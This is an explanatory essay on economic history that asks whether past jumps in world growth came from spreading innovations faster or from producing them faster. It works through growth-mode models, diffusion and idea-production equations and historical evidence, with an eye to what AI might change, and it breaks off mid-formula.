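# Did past jumps in economic growth come from spreading innovations faster or from producing them faster, and which would AI change?

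## Growth modes and the two explanations for them

World product, or gross world product, is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. It has grown over the long run for as far back as estimates go, but at very different speeds. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas before farming a doubling took many thousands of years at least. Historians usually place the big changes of pace in two episodes, the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution, but there is no agreement about what caused them. One family of explanations is that people found better ways to spread useful innovations, and another is that they found better ways to produce them. The answer matters for forecasting the effects of artificial intelligence (AI), which might speed up either process, or both.

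A growth mode is a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly steady rate, until it switches to a much faster one. The usual measure of that rate is the doubling time, which is how long the economy takes to double in size. At 3% growth a year, the doubling time is about 23 years.

### Hanson's model of world product

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the best-known formal statement of this idea. Nobody measured world product before modern times, so Hanson started from a reconstruction by the economic historian Brad De Long. De Long estimated output from population, because for most of history people lived near subsistence and higher productivity led to more people with little gain in income per head. He refined the estimate with a linear relation between population growth and income per head. For dates before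 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted newer population figures of about ten thousand humans two million years ago and about half a million at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BC. The resulting series had 54 data points.

Hanson first fitted a sum of exponentials:

W(t) = A₁·2^(t/D₁) + A₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Each term behaves like a separate sector with its own fixed doubling time D. A fast-growing term can start so small that it makes no visible difference to the total for a long time. Once it overtakes the slower terms, the whole economy grows at nearly its rate. Four terms fit the series with an average error of 1.8%. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious counterpart in history, and Hanson suspected it served only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

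The other form deals with that passage directly. It is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination, a formula economists use for things that can partly replace one another:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how sharply the economy switches between them. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with weight y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. At a = 1 the formula is again the plain sum. When a is large, the economy switches almost at once to whichever mode is bigger, and when a is close to zero, the weight shifts very slowly. Hanson's best fit put a at 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. At these values, the weight on farming takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, which is less than three farming doubling times. The same rise for industry takes about 430 years,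 or nearly seventy industry doubling times. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum of exponentials | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
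| (no clear counterpart) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The two figures for industry come from two fits to the same data. In the CES fit, the world is only halfway through its industrial transition in 2020, so the doubling time of about 15 years that Hanson observed is a blend of the old pace and a much faster new one. The sum of exponentials treats 15 years as the doubling time of the industrial mode itself. Hanson preferred the CES form, although it did worse in his one backtest. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century and the CES form 22-fold, compared with 37-fold in the actual series. In both fits, growth became roughly 250 times faster with farming. With industry it became between 60 and 140 times faster, depending on the fit.

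The figure for hunting is the least reliable. Growth from ten thousand people two million years ago to four million in 10,000 BC amounts to 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, so Hanson's number follows from the two endpoints alone. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects to both of the prehistoric estimates Hanson added. The ten thousand comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which living people descend, which may have been a small part of everyone then alive. The half million appears to be an arithmetic error, because the area and density assumed in its source multiply to 9.65 million. Roodman also criticizes De Long for adding an extra quadrupling to growth between 1800 and 2000, to account for better and more varied goods, without any such adjustment for earlier centuries. This makes growth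 under industry look faster, relative to farming, than it otherwise would.

### Innovation, production and diffusion

Suppose that farmers in one village breed a wheat that ripens two weeks early, and that a thousand villages come to grow it over the next few centuries. The wheat is an innovation, which means a new and useful technique, tool, organism or practice, whether or not anyone beyond its inventor uses it. Production of innovations means creating them, and for this wheat it ended once the first village had its seed. The wheat's later spread to other villages is diffusion, which means the spread of an existing innovation to other people, places, organisations or machines. A village adopts the wheat when it starts growing it, and its adoption lag is the time between the first village's use of the wheat and its own.

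While the early wheat is still spreading, the frontier of technology differs from the average. The frontier is the best technique known anywhere, which here is the early wheat. Average technology is whatever a typical village grows, which may be the old variety for a long time. A breeder who improves on the early wheat moves the frontier, while a merchant who carries its seed over the mountains raises the average without changing the frontier.

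Once the last village has switched to this wheat, output stays higher than before, but the wheat stops adding to growth. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, used tractors to illustrate the level effect in a reply to Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). The first few hundred farms to replace the plough may gain enormously and later ones less, and the gain is complete once every farm has a tractor. On Howes's account, what looks like smooth growth is a great many of these finite gains following closely on one another.

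Cases like the imaginary wheat are easy to find. Garfinkel attributes much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 to crops from elsewhere, together with land reclamation and wider markets. Early-ripening rice came from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and other crops came later from the Americas.

In the debate about AI, takeoff speed means how quickly the world moves from AI of roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Writers apply the term both to the ability of AI systems and to the growth of the economy, which can take off at different speeds. For example, a hugely capable system that hardly any firm had adopted would be a fast takeoff in ability but no takeoff yet in growth.

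### The two explanations

According to the diffusion explanation, each jump came when people gained a better way to pass innovations along. Candidates include language, long-distance trade routes, printing and networks of specialists. Hanson favors this explanation in *A History Of Foom*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the wheat example, villages breed new varieties about as often as before, but a good variety now reaches other villages within decades instead of centuries. The next breeder can then start from the best wheat in the region rather than whatever grows nearby. The economy grows faster even though no one has become better at inventing.

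The production explanation is that growth jumped because people began to produce innovations faster. A larger population contains more potential inventors, better methods let each of them find more, and stronger rewards draw more effort into the search. For example, a group of villages might breed a new seed variety every ten years instead of every hundred, even if seed spreads between them no faster than before. Most models of this kind contain a feedback loop. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes one in which rising output over the last 10,000 years added to labour, capital and technology, which raised output again. Hanson also used the idea in a 2008 article, quoted by Econlib (2008), where he wrote that a larger economy lets its members explore more innovations, and that this counteracts the exhaustion of the easy ones.

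A growth mode is defined by its growth rate alone, and Hanson's fits use only dates and totals. Either explanation adds a claim about cause that the curve cannot settle, because faster crop breeding and a faster seed trade could produce the same curve. The curve also doesn't explain why a new mode starts when it does. Commenting on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman pointed out that the sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the beginnings of every later revolution already existed two million years ago and needed only time to grow large enough to notice. Hanson suggested that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. Such a threshold is compatible with either explanation, since a trade network needs enough settled people to trade, and organised research needs farmers who can feed enough other people.

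Growth may also not be steady within a mode. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If so, the percentage growth rate of productivity falls during a mode, and the single doubling time is an approximation.

### One acceleration instead of several modes

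Some researchers doubt that there are separate modes at all. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a curve whose growth rate rises with its own size. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), but curves of this type do run to infinity at a finite date. The general form is

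growth rate of y = s·y^B

If B is zero, y grows exponentially at a constant rate. If B is above zero, each doubling of y takes less time than the one before.

Roodman fitted this equation to world product since 10,000 BC and added continuous random shocks, so that a plague or the fall of an empire can set the economy back and delay later growth. The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. In a plain-language version for the funder Open Philanthropy, Roodman describes the farming and industrial revolutions as "gentle ripples" on one long climb. The fitted model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the equation must fail before then, and that the world economy is less stable than textbook models suggest.

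Roodman's own checks go against the idea of a continuous acceleration. For each date, he refitted his model to earlier data only and compared the actual figure with the simulated futures. World product was at the 95th percentile of the simulations in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913, while the figures since 1990 are all at low percentiles. Growth in the nineteenth century was thus faster than a continuous acceleration would predict, and recent growth has been slower. Roodman has since said that the accelerations may well be episodic.

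Garfinkel makes a more basic objection, that the premodern numbers are too poor to show a trend. The population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC in an influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer trace back, as far as Garfinkel could tell, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Arithmetic by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took the other side in the discussion, shows how much depends on such numbers. If the world grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, and had always grown at that pace, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the preceding ten thousand years. Nobody believes that, so growth must have sped up at some point before industry. But if the figure for the year 0 is too low, and the world only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold, and the case for an early acceleration is gone. When Garfinkel estimated B from population data up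 to 1700, the range was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero.

Garfinkel leans towards a one-off change of regime around the Industrial Revolution, partly because that revolution was so local. Britain had a tiny share of the world's people, while China, with perhaps thirty times as many, saw little technical progress in the same period, which is hard to explain if scale drove growth. Christiano replied that throwing out bad data leaves both views short of evidence. He added that a model with three modes has more free parameters to help it fit, fits the better data after 1500 badly, and owes much of its appeal to the folk belief in revolutions that the data were supposed to test. The last point seems fair, though it doesn't make the ancient data any more reliable.

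A mixture is possible too. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko 2025) finds that world population grew exponentially until about 3000 BC and then gradually faster than exponentially. Around 1693 it switched to a steeper curve, adding people about four times as fast, and since 2000 it has dropped below that curve. According to Roodman, the database used for the early figures largely recycles the same older population estimates, so Garfinkel's objection applies to the findings before 1700 no less than to Kremer's paper.

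Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, observes that another large speed-up is plausible this century whether past growth accelerated continuously or moved through a series of modes, though he thinks the case is somewhat weaker if it rests on modes alone. If Roodman's picture is right, the jumps do not need separate causes, but something must still make a larger economy grow faster. Larger populations might invent more, or they might pass inventions on more quickly. Roodman's model assumes that each innovation spreads around the globe "at infinite speed", a simplification that his Open Philanthropy article acknowledges. Diffusion therefore cannot improve in the model, so the model cannot help to choose between the two explanations.

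## How invention and spread combine into one growth rate

Many economic models of diffusion make the opposite simplification to Roodman's. They take the pace of invention as given and describe how far typical practice lags behind the latest inventions. In such models, faster spread looks like a one-time gain. But it can raise growth permanently if inventors depend on the innovations that have reached them. The worked examples below use round, illustrative rates rather than estimates.

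### A lagging average

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from American farming, where better-educated farmers tended to take up new techniques sooner. An educated farmer could read about a new seed and judge whether it was promising, while a less educated one prudently waited to see a neighbour succeed with it. Let A be the frontier of technology and T the average (Nelson and Phelps use the two letters the other way round). Their equation is then

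dT/dt = θ(A − T)

Each year, average technology closes a fraction θ of its gap to the frontier, so the average adoption lag is 1/θ, or 50 years if θ is 2%. Nelson and Phelps made θ depend on education, but cheaper books or better roads could raise it too.

Suppose the frontier grows at a steady rate g, whatever happens to T. A wide gap makes T grow faster than A and a narrow one makes it grow more slowly, so the ratio between them settles at

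T/A = θ/(θ + g)

With g and θ both at 2%, average technology T is half of A. If θ then doubles to 4%, T gradually rises to two thirds of A, a third higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth in T jumps from 2% to 4% at first, then falls to about 2.8% after 12 years and 2.1% after 40, on its way back to 2%. Faster spread therefore raises the level of T but not its long-run growth rate, and even instant spread could only double T once.

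A starting ratio of one half is plausible for a modern country. In *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2014) report how many years earlier the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does. Uruguay's electricity output per person in 1990 matched the American figure for 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per head in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years. If the frontier grows at 2% a year, a 41-year lag means T is about 44% of A.

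The level effect depends on the shape of the equation, however. In Nelson and Phelps's version, a country's catch-up growth has no upper limit, so a country that falls far enough behind always ends up growing as fast as the leader. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared this with a logistic version. Leaving out the follower's own inventions, it is

growth rate of T = θ(1 − T/A)

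In the logistic version, catch-up growth can never exceed θ. If θ is below g, the follower falls further behind and its growth rate approaches θ. With the frontier growing at 2%, raising θ from 1% to 3% would lift the follower's long-run growth from 1% to 2%, which is a growth effect. Benhabib and Spiegel fitted both versions to the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the logistic one fitted better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep pace with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the threshold was estimated from the same data. In either version, a country that only copies cannot grow faster than the frontier forever, so faster spread can speed up growth in the world as a whole only if it also speeds up growth at the frontier.

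### Inventors who start from average practice

Economists describe the movement of the frontier with an idea production function, a formula for the rate of new ideas. A common form is

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

R is research effort, such as the number of people trying to invent things, and δ is how productive that effort is. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many of them find less than twice as much. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δR^λ/A^β. If β is above zero, this rate falls as technology advances unless research effort rises enough to compensate.

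In the simplest case, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate is δR. A fixed number of researchers then produces steady growth for ever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article for general readers from the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, explains that Paul Romer used this form in a 1990 model that later won him a Nobel Prize.

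The A on the right-hand side of the formula means that every inventor starts from the best technique known anywhere. But a breeder who has never heard of the best wheat, two valleys away, cannot improve on it. Suppose instead that inventors build on average technology:

dA/dt = δRT

The frontier now grows at δR times T/A, while T follows the Nelson–Phelps equation as before. In a steady state, both grow at the same rate g, which must satisfy

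g = δR·θ/(θ + g)

If δR is 4% and θ is 2%, growth is 2% and T is half of A. Doubling θ permanently raises growth to about 2.5%, because inventors have better techniques to start from. The table compares this with the earlier case, in which the frontier grew at 2% regardless of θ.

| Speed of spread, θ | T/A, independent frontier | Growth, independent frontier | T/A, inventors build on T | Growth, inventors build on T |
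|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 2% | 39% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 50% | 2% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 67% | 2% | 62% | 2.5% |
| 8% | 80% | 2% | 73% | 2.9% |
| Instant | 100% | 2% | 100% | 4.0% |

When spread is very slow compared with invention, growth is close to the square root of θ times δR. Quadrupling either θ or δR then doubles growth, so faster spread and faster invention can explain a jump equally well. When spread is already fast, speeding it up further adds almost nothing to growth, while more research raises growth nearly in proportion.

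Growth also cannot exceed δR, because T cannot exceed A. Faster spread alone can therefore multiply growth by at most the initial A/T, which is two in the example.

Hanson's fits put the jump in growth from farming to industry between 60-fold and 140-fold. For spread alone to produce a 60-fold jump in this model, the frontier during the farming era must have been at least 60 times as productive as typical practice, and spread must have become practically instant afterwards. The farming economy doubled every 900 years, or grew about 0.077% a year, which is slow enough for even slow diffusion to keep up with the frontier fairly well. If the average adoption lag was a thousand years, typical practice was still 56% as productive as the frontier, and instant spread would not have doubled growth. A 60-fold gap requires an average lag of about 77,000 years, several times longer than farming has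 existed.

Direct evidence on past gaps is thin, but it does not suggest a gap anywhere near 60-fold. Comin and Mestieri describe an index that scores the territory of each modern country from 0 to 1 on whether its people had a set of 24 advanced technologies in 1500. The average was 0.87 in Europe and 0.14 in the Americas, a sixfold difference between continents that had had very little contact. The index measures whether techniques were present, not how productive they were, so it gives only a rough idea of the gap. Still, if this model is roughly right, faster spread could explain only a small part of the industrial jump, and δR must have risen a lot.

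That conclusion is weakest in its treatment of δ, which the model takes as a fact about inventors, although contact between people may change it. A clockmaker who meets a miner may think of a pump that neither would have invented alone, in which case a better network raises δ as well as θ. Someone who favors the diffusion explanation could reasonably count the increase in δ as a result of spread. The ceiling applies only to the narrower claim that people invented just as well as before and simply heard about the best techniques sooner.

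### When ideas get harder to find

So far we have assumed that β is zero. The best-known evidence that it is higher comes from Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists. They found, as EIG reports, that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. With λ at 1, this means A^β for chips has risen 18-fold. The economists found the same pattern in several other industries.

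Teresa Fort and four coauthors dispute this. Using more than four decades of data on American firms, they find that research spending produces at least as many ideas per dollar as it used to, and that ideas contribute about as much to a firm's growth. The part of growth common to all firms, whether or not they have ideas, has fallen instead. They do not identify the cause, but EIG suggests slower diffusion from the leading firms to the rest, regulation and slower growth of the labour supply as possibilities. In the equation dA/dt = δRT, a fall in T/A would slow the frontier's growth exactly as a fall in δ would, so the aggregate slowdown is consistent with either explanation. Counting ideas firm by firm is a better test, although it relies on patents, which measure ideas imperfectly.

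If β is above zero, growth stays constant only when R^λ rises as fast as A^β. Long-run growth is then

g = λn/β

where n is the growth rate of research effort. Neither δ nor θ appears in this formula. Faster spread therefore has only a level effect in the long run, even when inventors build on T. At first they have better starting points and the frontier speeds up. But this brings them sooner to the harder ideas, and growth sinks back until it again matches the growth of research.

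The level effect can still be large. With β = 0.5, λ = 1 and research effort growing at 1% a year, long-run growth is 2%. If inventors build on T, so that dA/dt = δR·T^(1−β), doubling θ from 2% to 4% eventually raises T by 78%, compared with 33% when the frontier did not depend on T. With β = 0.1, and research growing at only 0.2% so that long-run growth is still 2%, T ends up nearly 18 times higher. The economy then takes about 450 years to cover half of the remaining distance to its new path, so someone watching for a century would reasonably call this a growth effect. An increase in δ works in the same way, so a small β makes it hard to tell from a few generations of data whether any jump in growth is permanent.

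Buera and Oberfield (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, reach a similar result from a more detailed model. A producer's new idea combines an original component with an insight from someone else, such as a foreign firm that sells in the same country. Its productivity is the original component multiplied by the other producer's productivity raised to a power below one. A better insight leads to a better idea but is harder to improve on, so lasting growth requires ideas to arrive faster and faster. A country that opens to trade, or whose producers begin to have ideas more often, grows faster for a time and ends at a permanently higher level. When Buera and Oberfield fitted the model to trade between 1962 and 2000, it accounted for over a third of productivity growth in China, South Korea and Taiwan, so even their dramatic growth may have been partly a temporary rise to a higher level.

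### Growth from copying better producers

In one family of models, diffusion seems to drive growth by itself. In the version by Lucas and Moll (2014), in *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, people divide their time between producing goods and searching for better ways to produce them. A searcher occasionally meets someone at random, and if the other person is more productive, the searcher copies the method. Nobody invents anything. Growth nevertheless continues for ever, at a rate given by

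growth rate = average meeting rate × thickness of the upper tail

The upper tail is the part of the population with very high productivity, and a thicker tail means such people are more common. Lucas and Moll mostly use a thickness of 0.5, which fits American earnings data. At that value, the number of people above a high level of productivity is a quarter of the number above half that level. Suppose each person has an average of one meeting every 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. Copying then makes the share of people above any very high level grow by 4% a year, so it quadruples in about 35 years. By then, as many people exceed that level as used to exceed half of it, so productivity has doubled, which is growth of 2% a year.

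Growth in this model is proportional to the meeting rate, with no ceiling, so meeting people 60 times as often would make the economy grow 60 times as fast. This is because the gap between the best and the typical producer has no limit. Lucas and Moll assume a stock of good ideas that never runs out, and they acknowledge that, taken literally, this means all knowledge already exists at the start. Some hunter would already be as productive as a modern factory worker, but no one else would have met him yet.

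In another version of their model, Lucas and Moll let people occasionally draw an innovation from an outside source. Making these draws rarer does not slow long-run growth, and Lucas and Moll conclude that diffusion rather than innovation drives growth in their economy. But lasting growth still requires a thick tail in either the starting population or the source. When what people know at the start is limited, the thick tail must be in the source, so that a rare draw can be enormously better than anything in use. The source also stays the same however much people know, so an inventor is as likely to hit on the transistor before metalworking as after it. The assumption about the source therefore already includes much of what the production explanation needs to explain.

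Jesse Perla and Christopher Tonetti published a similar model in the same journal issue. In their model, people below a certain productivity only search and those above it only produce. In a later paper, *The Growth Dynamics of Innovation, Diffusion, and the Technology Frontier* (2014), Perla, Tonetti and Benhabib point out that growth cannot continue forever with a finite frontier and no new ideas. They add firms that can choose to innovate, adopt or carry on as they are, so innovators keep pushing the frontier out.

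Luttmer (2012), in *Eventually, Noise and Imitation Implies Balanced Growth*, found a way to do without the endless stock of ideas. Each firm's productivity drifts up and down at random, and firms copy those that do better. In the simplest case, which Lucas and Moll summarize, firms get no better on average by their own efforts. Growth is then

g = σ√(2α)

where σ is the size of the random changes and α is the rate of learning from others. If σ is 10% a year and α is 2%, growth is 2%. The random changes supply new methods, good and bad, and imitation keeps the good ones. Without imitation the average firm would stand still, and without the random changes the firms would all converge on the best existing method and stop there. A 60-fold jump would take random changes 60 times as large, or learning 3,600 times as fast.

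Spread and invention may not be independent in these models. In Lucas and Moll's model, people search too little because they ignore the benefit to others who will later learn from them. When people can also pick up knowledge passively, from anyone who happens to approach them, they search even less and growth falls. Benhabib and Spiegel raise the same problem for inventors, asking why any firm should pay to innovate if it can wait and get the technology for free. For firms to innovate, either innovators must have some protection or imitation must cost something. A change that makes copying easier may therefore raise θ but lower R, so growth could rise or fall.

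### Techniques that people forget

Nobody in Lucas and Moll's model ever forgets anything. In real societies, a technique can die with the last person who knows it, and including this loss changes what better spread can achieve. Let n be the number of techniques in use:

dn/dt = μ + (c − ℓ)n

People invent μ techniques from scratch each year. Each existing technique also leads to new ones at rate c, as when someone who has a bow thinks of a bow drill. People forget each technique at rate ℓ.

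If ℓ is greater than c, n levels off at μ/(ℓ − c). For example, suppose c is 1.0% a year, ℓ is 1.1%, and people invent one technique from scratch every ten years. Then n levels off at 100 techniques. At that point people still come up with about 11 new techniques a decade, ten of them based on old ones, but they also forget 11.

If the rate of forgetting, ℓ, now falls from 1.1% to 0.9%, the stock of techniques no longer levels off. Its growth rate settles towards 0.1% a year, at which the stock doubles about every 693 years. Raising c to 1.2% and leaving ℓ at 1.1% has the same effect. The growth rate depends only on the difference between c and ℓ, so we cannot tell from it whether people became better at inventing or at remembering.

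The earlier ceiling of A/T does not apply here, since going from no growth to some growth is an unlimited proportional increase. But growth can never exceed c, even if people forget nothing. If output rises in proportion to the number of techniques, the industrial era's doubling time of 15 years requires c to be at least 4.6% a year. For less forgetting to explain the whole industrial jump, c must have been that high throughout the farming era too, with ℓ just below it, at about 4.5%. It seems unlikely that the average technique lasted only about 22 years before people forgot it, or that the two rates stayed almost equal for thousands of years. A plateau in a hunting society does not require such a close match, because it occurs whenever ℓ is above c. Better retention is therefore a more plausible explanation for an escape from near-stagnation than for the much later jump to industry.

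How fast people forget a technique depends partly on transmission fidelity, which is how completely a skill survives being passed from one learner to the next, and partly on how many people know it. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process, and the number of cultural traits* (Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2025) models a population in which people invent at a constant rate and learn everything known by the person they copy. When someone dies, their knowledge is lost unless someone else has copied it. Knowledge that only a few people hold tends to spread if people learn from one another more often than they die, and otherwise tends to vanish. In simulations, the number of techniques grows linearly, then collapses to almost nothing at random moments. Growth is linear rather than exponential because techniques in this model do not give rise to others.

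Faster spread can lower ℓ because more people know each technique. It can also raise c because more people can then build on each technique. A new trade route could do both at once, so neither c nor δ measures inventiveness alone.

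## The case that each jump came from better sharing

Hanson's own argument for the diffusion explanation is historical rather than mathematical. He made it in *A History Of Foom*, a short post on Overcoming Bias written no later than 29 January 2013, when another blog copied it. ("Foom" is slang in the AI debate for a sudden explosion in ability.) Many things changed at about the same time in each of the three great transitions, and Hanson tries to pick out the one change that made the others possible. Each time, he picks a new way of sharing innovations.

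### Copying, trade routes and specialists

The first transition is the rise of humans. In most animals, useful behaviour builds up mainly through genes, which pass only from parents to offspring and improve very slowly. Humans could copy one another reliably enough for a useful behaviour to outlast the individual who discovered it, so others could improve on it. Chimpanzees also copy one another, but not well enough for improvements to keep accumulating. Hanson thinks a strong capacity for ritual was clearly key. Language, cooking and large bands on good terms with their neighbours helped, but may not have been essential.

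Farming let innovations spread through a new channel, long-distance trade in seeds and animals. A hunting technique spreads only if someone watches it closely and practises it, but a farmer can plant a domesticated seed without learning how to breed, because the seed already contains the results of the breeder's work. The same seeds and animals were also useful in many environments. Farming made trade easier too, because farmers stay where traders can find them, live closer together and can make more use of heavy equipment.

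In the industrial era, innovations began to spread through networks of specialists. According to Hanson, the first burst of productivity in the Industrial Revolution came in farming and had little to do with machines. Farmers who were amateur scientists ran many small trials on their own land and reported the results to others who grew similar crops in similar conditions, through journals and meetings like those of scientific societies. A journal can go straight to the people who can use a result, however far apart they live, whereas seed moves from one place to the next. Machines suited these networks even better than crops did, because they depend less on local conditions and people can use an improved machine without understanding the improvement.

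Hanson repeated the last claim in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016). He said the primary cause of the Industrial Revolution was new systems of communication between experts, rather than the steam engine or any other invention. But he also said that Europeans then were generally better than other people at gaining knowledge and producing innovations, which is closer to the production explanation. And he did not put sharing first in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), where he wrote that a revolutionary speed-up in growth requires "an unprecedented and remarkable enabling tool".

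Two of the three cases involve more than a new channel for sharing innovations. A trade route can carry seeds only after someone has domesticated the plant, so the change at the start of farming came partly from people beginning to produce innovations that were more portable. The amateur scientists' trials also produced innovations. If farmers had run ten times as many trials and shared the results no better than before, farming would still have improved.

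Trade also cannot explain why farming began in both Eurasia and the Americas, since no trade route joined them. *Collective Learning as a Key Concept in Big History* (Baker 2015) dates the first farming of wheat and barley in Southwest Asia to at least 10,000 years ago. By 8,000 years ago, people in East Asia were using millet, and people in the Americas had domesticated maize and llamas. Hanson's claim, however, is about how quickly improvements accumulated after farming began. The low technology scores of the Americas in 1500 fit this claim, since farmers there could exchange crops and animals with fewer other people. But fewer people also means fewer inventors, which could also explain the low scores.

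### The growth of scientific journals

The main numerical clue comes from Hanson's 2000 paper on growth modes. In his model, a new mode grows at its own fast rate even while it is too small to notice, so he looked for something that was doubling every 6 to 15 years before the whole economy did. Scientific journals seemed to fit, because their number had doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product took around a century to double. Hanson suggested that the industrial mode might depend on specialists exchanging knowledge by subject, and the farming mode on less specialised people passing seeds and artifacts from place to place.

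Hanson added that the evidence supports this "though only weakly", and called it a rough coincidence of dates and rates. He could choose from several measures of science that grew at different speeds, with important discoveries doubling every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. A 15-year doubling time matches industry in the sum of exponentials, but the CES fit, which Hanson preferred, gives 6.3 years. Matching that would require a much broader measure of scientific activity. Hanson also points out that many things grow faster than the economy for a while, then slow down as its size begins to limit them.

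The journal figures come from Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer in the measurement of science. In an email discussion, Hanson (1998) read the 15-year doubling off a chart in Price's book *Little Science, Big Science*. Newer counts look less steady. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, sorted 755 million references from modern publications by the year of the work cited. The count grew by less than 1% a year until about 1750, then by just under 3% a year until the period between the world wars. At the second rate, the count doubles about every 24 years, and even that may overstate how fast science grew, because scientists rarely cite very old work.

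*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2021), a later count, used publication records from four databases, only one of which reaches back before 1800. The total number of publications doubled every 24.5 years between 1675 and 1809, and every 12.6 years between 1815 and 1882.

In both counts, science sped up around the time of the Industrial Revolution or after it began. This timing weakens the clue, because Hanson was looking for a process that had already reached the new pace. It also raises the possibility that industry drove science. Bornmann and colleagues treat money as a necessary input to research, and a richer country can pay for more researchers and journals.

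A scientific paper is a product of research as well as a way to spread it. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing in the twentieth century. After adjusting for co-authorship, the study found that each of them published no more than their predecessors had, so the growth in papers came from an increase in the number of researchers. If the same was true in earlier centuries, the number of papers reflects research effort (R in the idea production function) at least as much as it reflects the speed of spread.

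### Writing and printing as forerunners

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, describes a related pattern in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*. He calls each jump in growth a "ka-boom", in which the "ka" is a change in how people handle information and the "boom" is the physical use of the new knowledge. The "ka" was the printing press and science for industry, and writing and what Hall calls proto-writing, such as cave pictures and tally marks, for farming. Like Hanson, he noticed that the number of scientific papers doubled every 15 years, and he reasoned that the pace of the "ka" indicates how fast the economy will grow afterward. The next "ka" is computers and the internet, which improve with a doubling time of about a year. Hall therefore expects the economy to double about once a year after a transition between the 2020s and the 2040s.

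Hall admits this is a guess, because nobody can measure how fast proto-writing grew. The dates are a more serious problem. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia around 3200 BC, about five thousand years after people there began to farm, so it came after the jump. People made cave pictures tens of thousands of years before farming, which leaves a very long delay before the "boom". With so many technologies and dates to choose from, one could find an information technology that preceded almost any jump.

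### Collective learning and the collective brain

Big history is the study of the human past as one part of the history of the universe. The historian David Christian made collective learning one of its central ideas. Baker defines collective learning as the ability to accumulate more innovation in each generation than the next one loses. In the equation for techniques that people forget, this roughly means that c, the rate at which old techniques lead to new ones, exceeds ℓ, the rate of forgetting. Like Hanson, Baker doubts that language started the process, and thinks it made learning that had already begun more efficient.

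Baker's best evidence that contact matters comes from groups that lost it. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Its people later stopped making bone tools and fishing gear, and by the time Europeans arrived, their toolkit had only 24 items, compared with hundreds on the mainland. Some Inuit lost the knowledge of how to build kayaks after a plague, and regained it only when migrants from Baffin Island brought it back. The Inuit case is a particularly clear example of sharing because nobody had to reinvent the kayak.

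But collective learning is a theory of production as well as diffusion. Better techniques feed more people, and some of the additional people invent further techniques. Baker attributes the faster innovation after farming began to the larger number of minds as well as the shorter distances between them, so his account supports the production explanation as much as it supports Hanson's.

The collective brain is a more precise theory of the same kind. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that innovations come from networks of people who learn from one another, rather than from lone geniuses. For example, at least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan succeeded commercially. New ideas arise through luck, small improvements and the recombination of existing ideas. How quickly they arise depends on how many people each learner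 can learn from, how accurately learners copy, and how much their versions of what they copy differ.

An earlier model by Henrich shows how these three factors interact. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, which is small when transmission fidelity is high. Results vary, however, by an amount β, and occasionally a learner does better than the person they copied. That learner becomes the one whom the next generation copies. If the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, the best skill changes in each generation by an average of

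β(ln N + 0.58) − α

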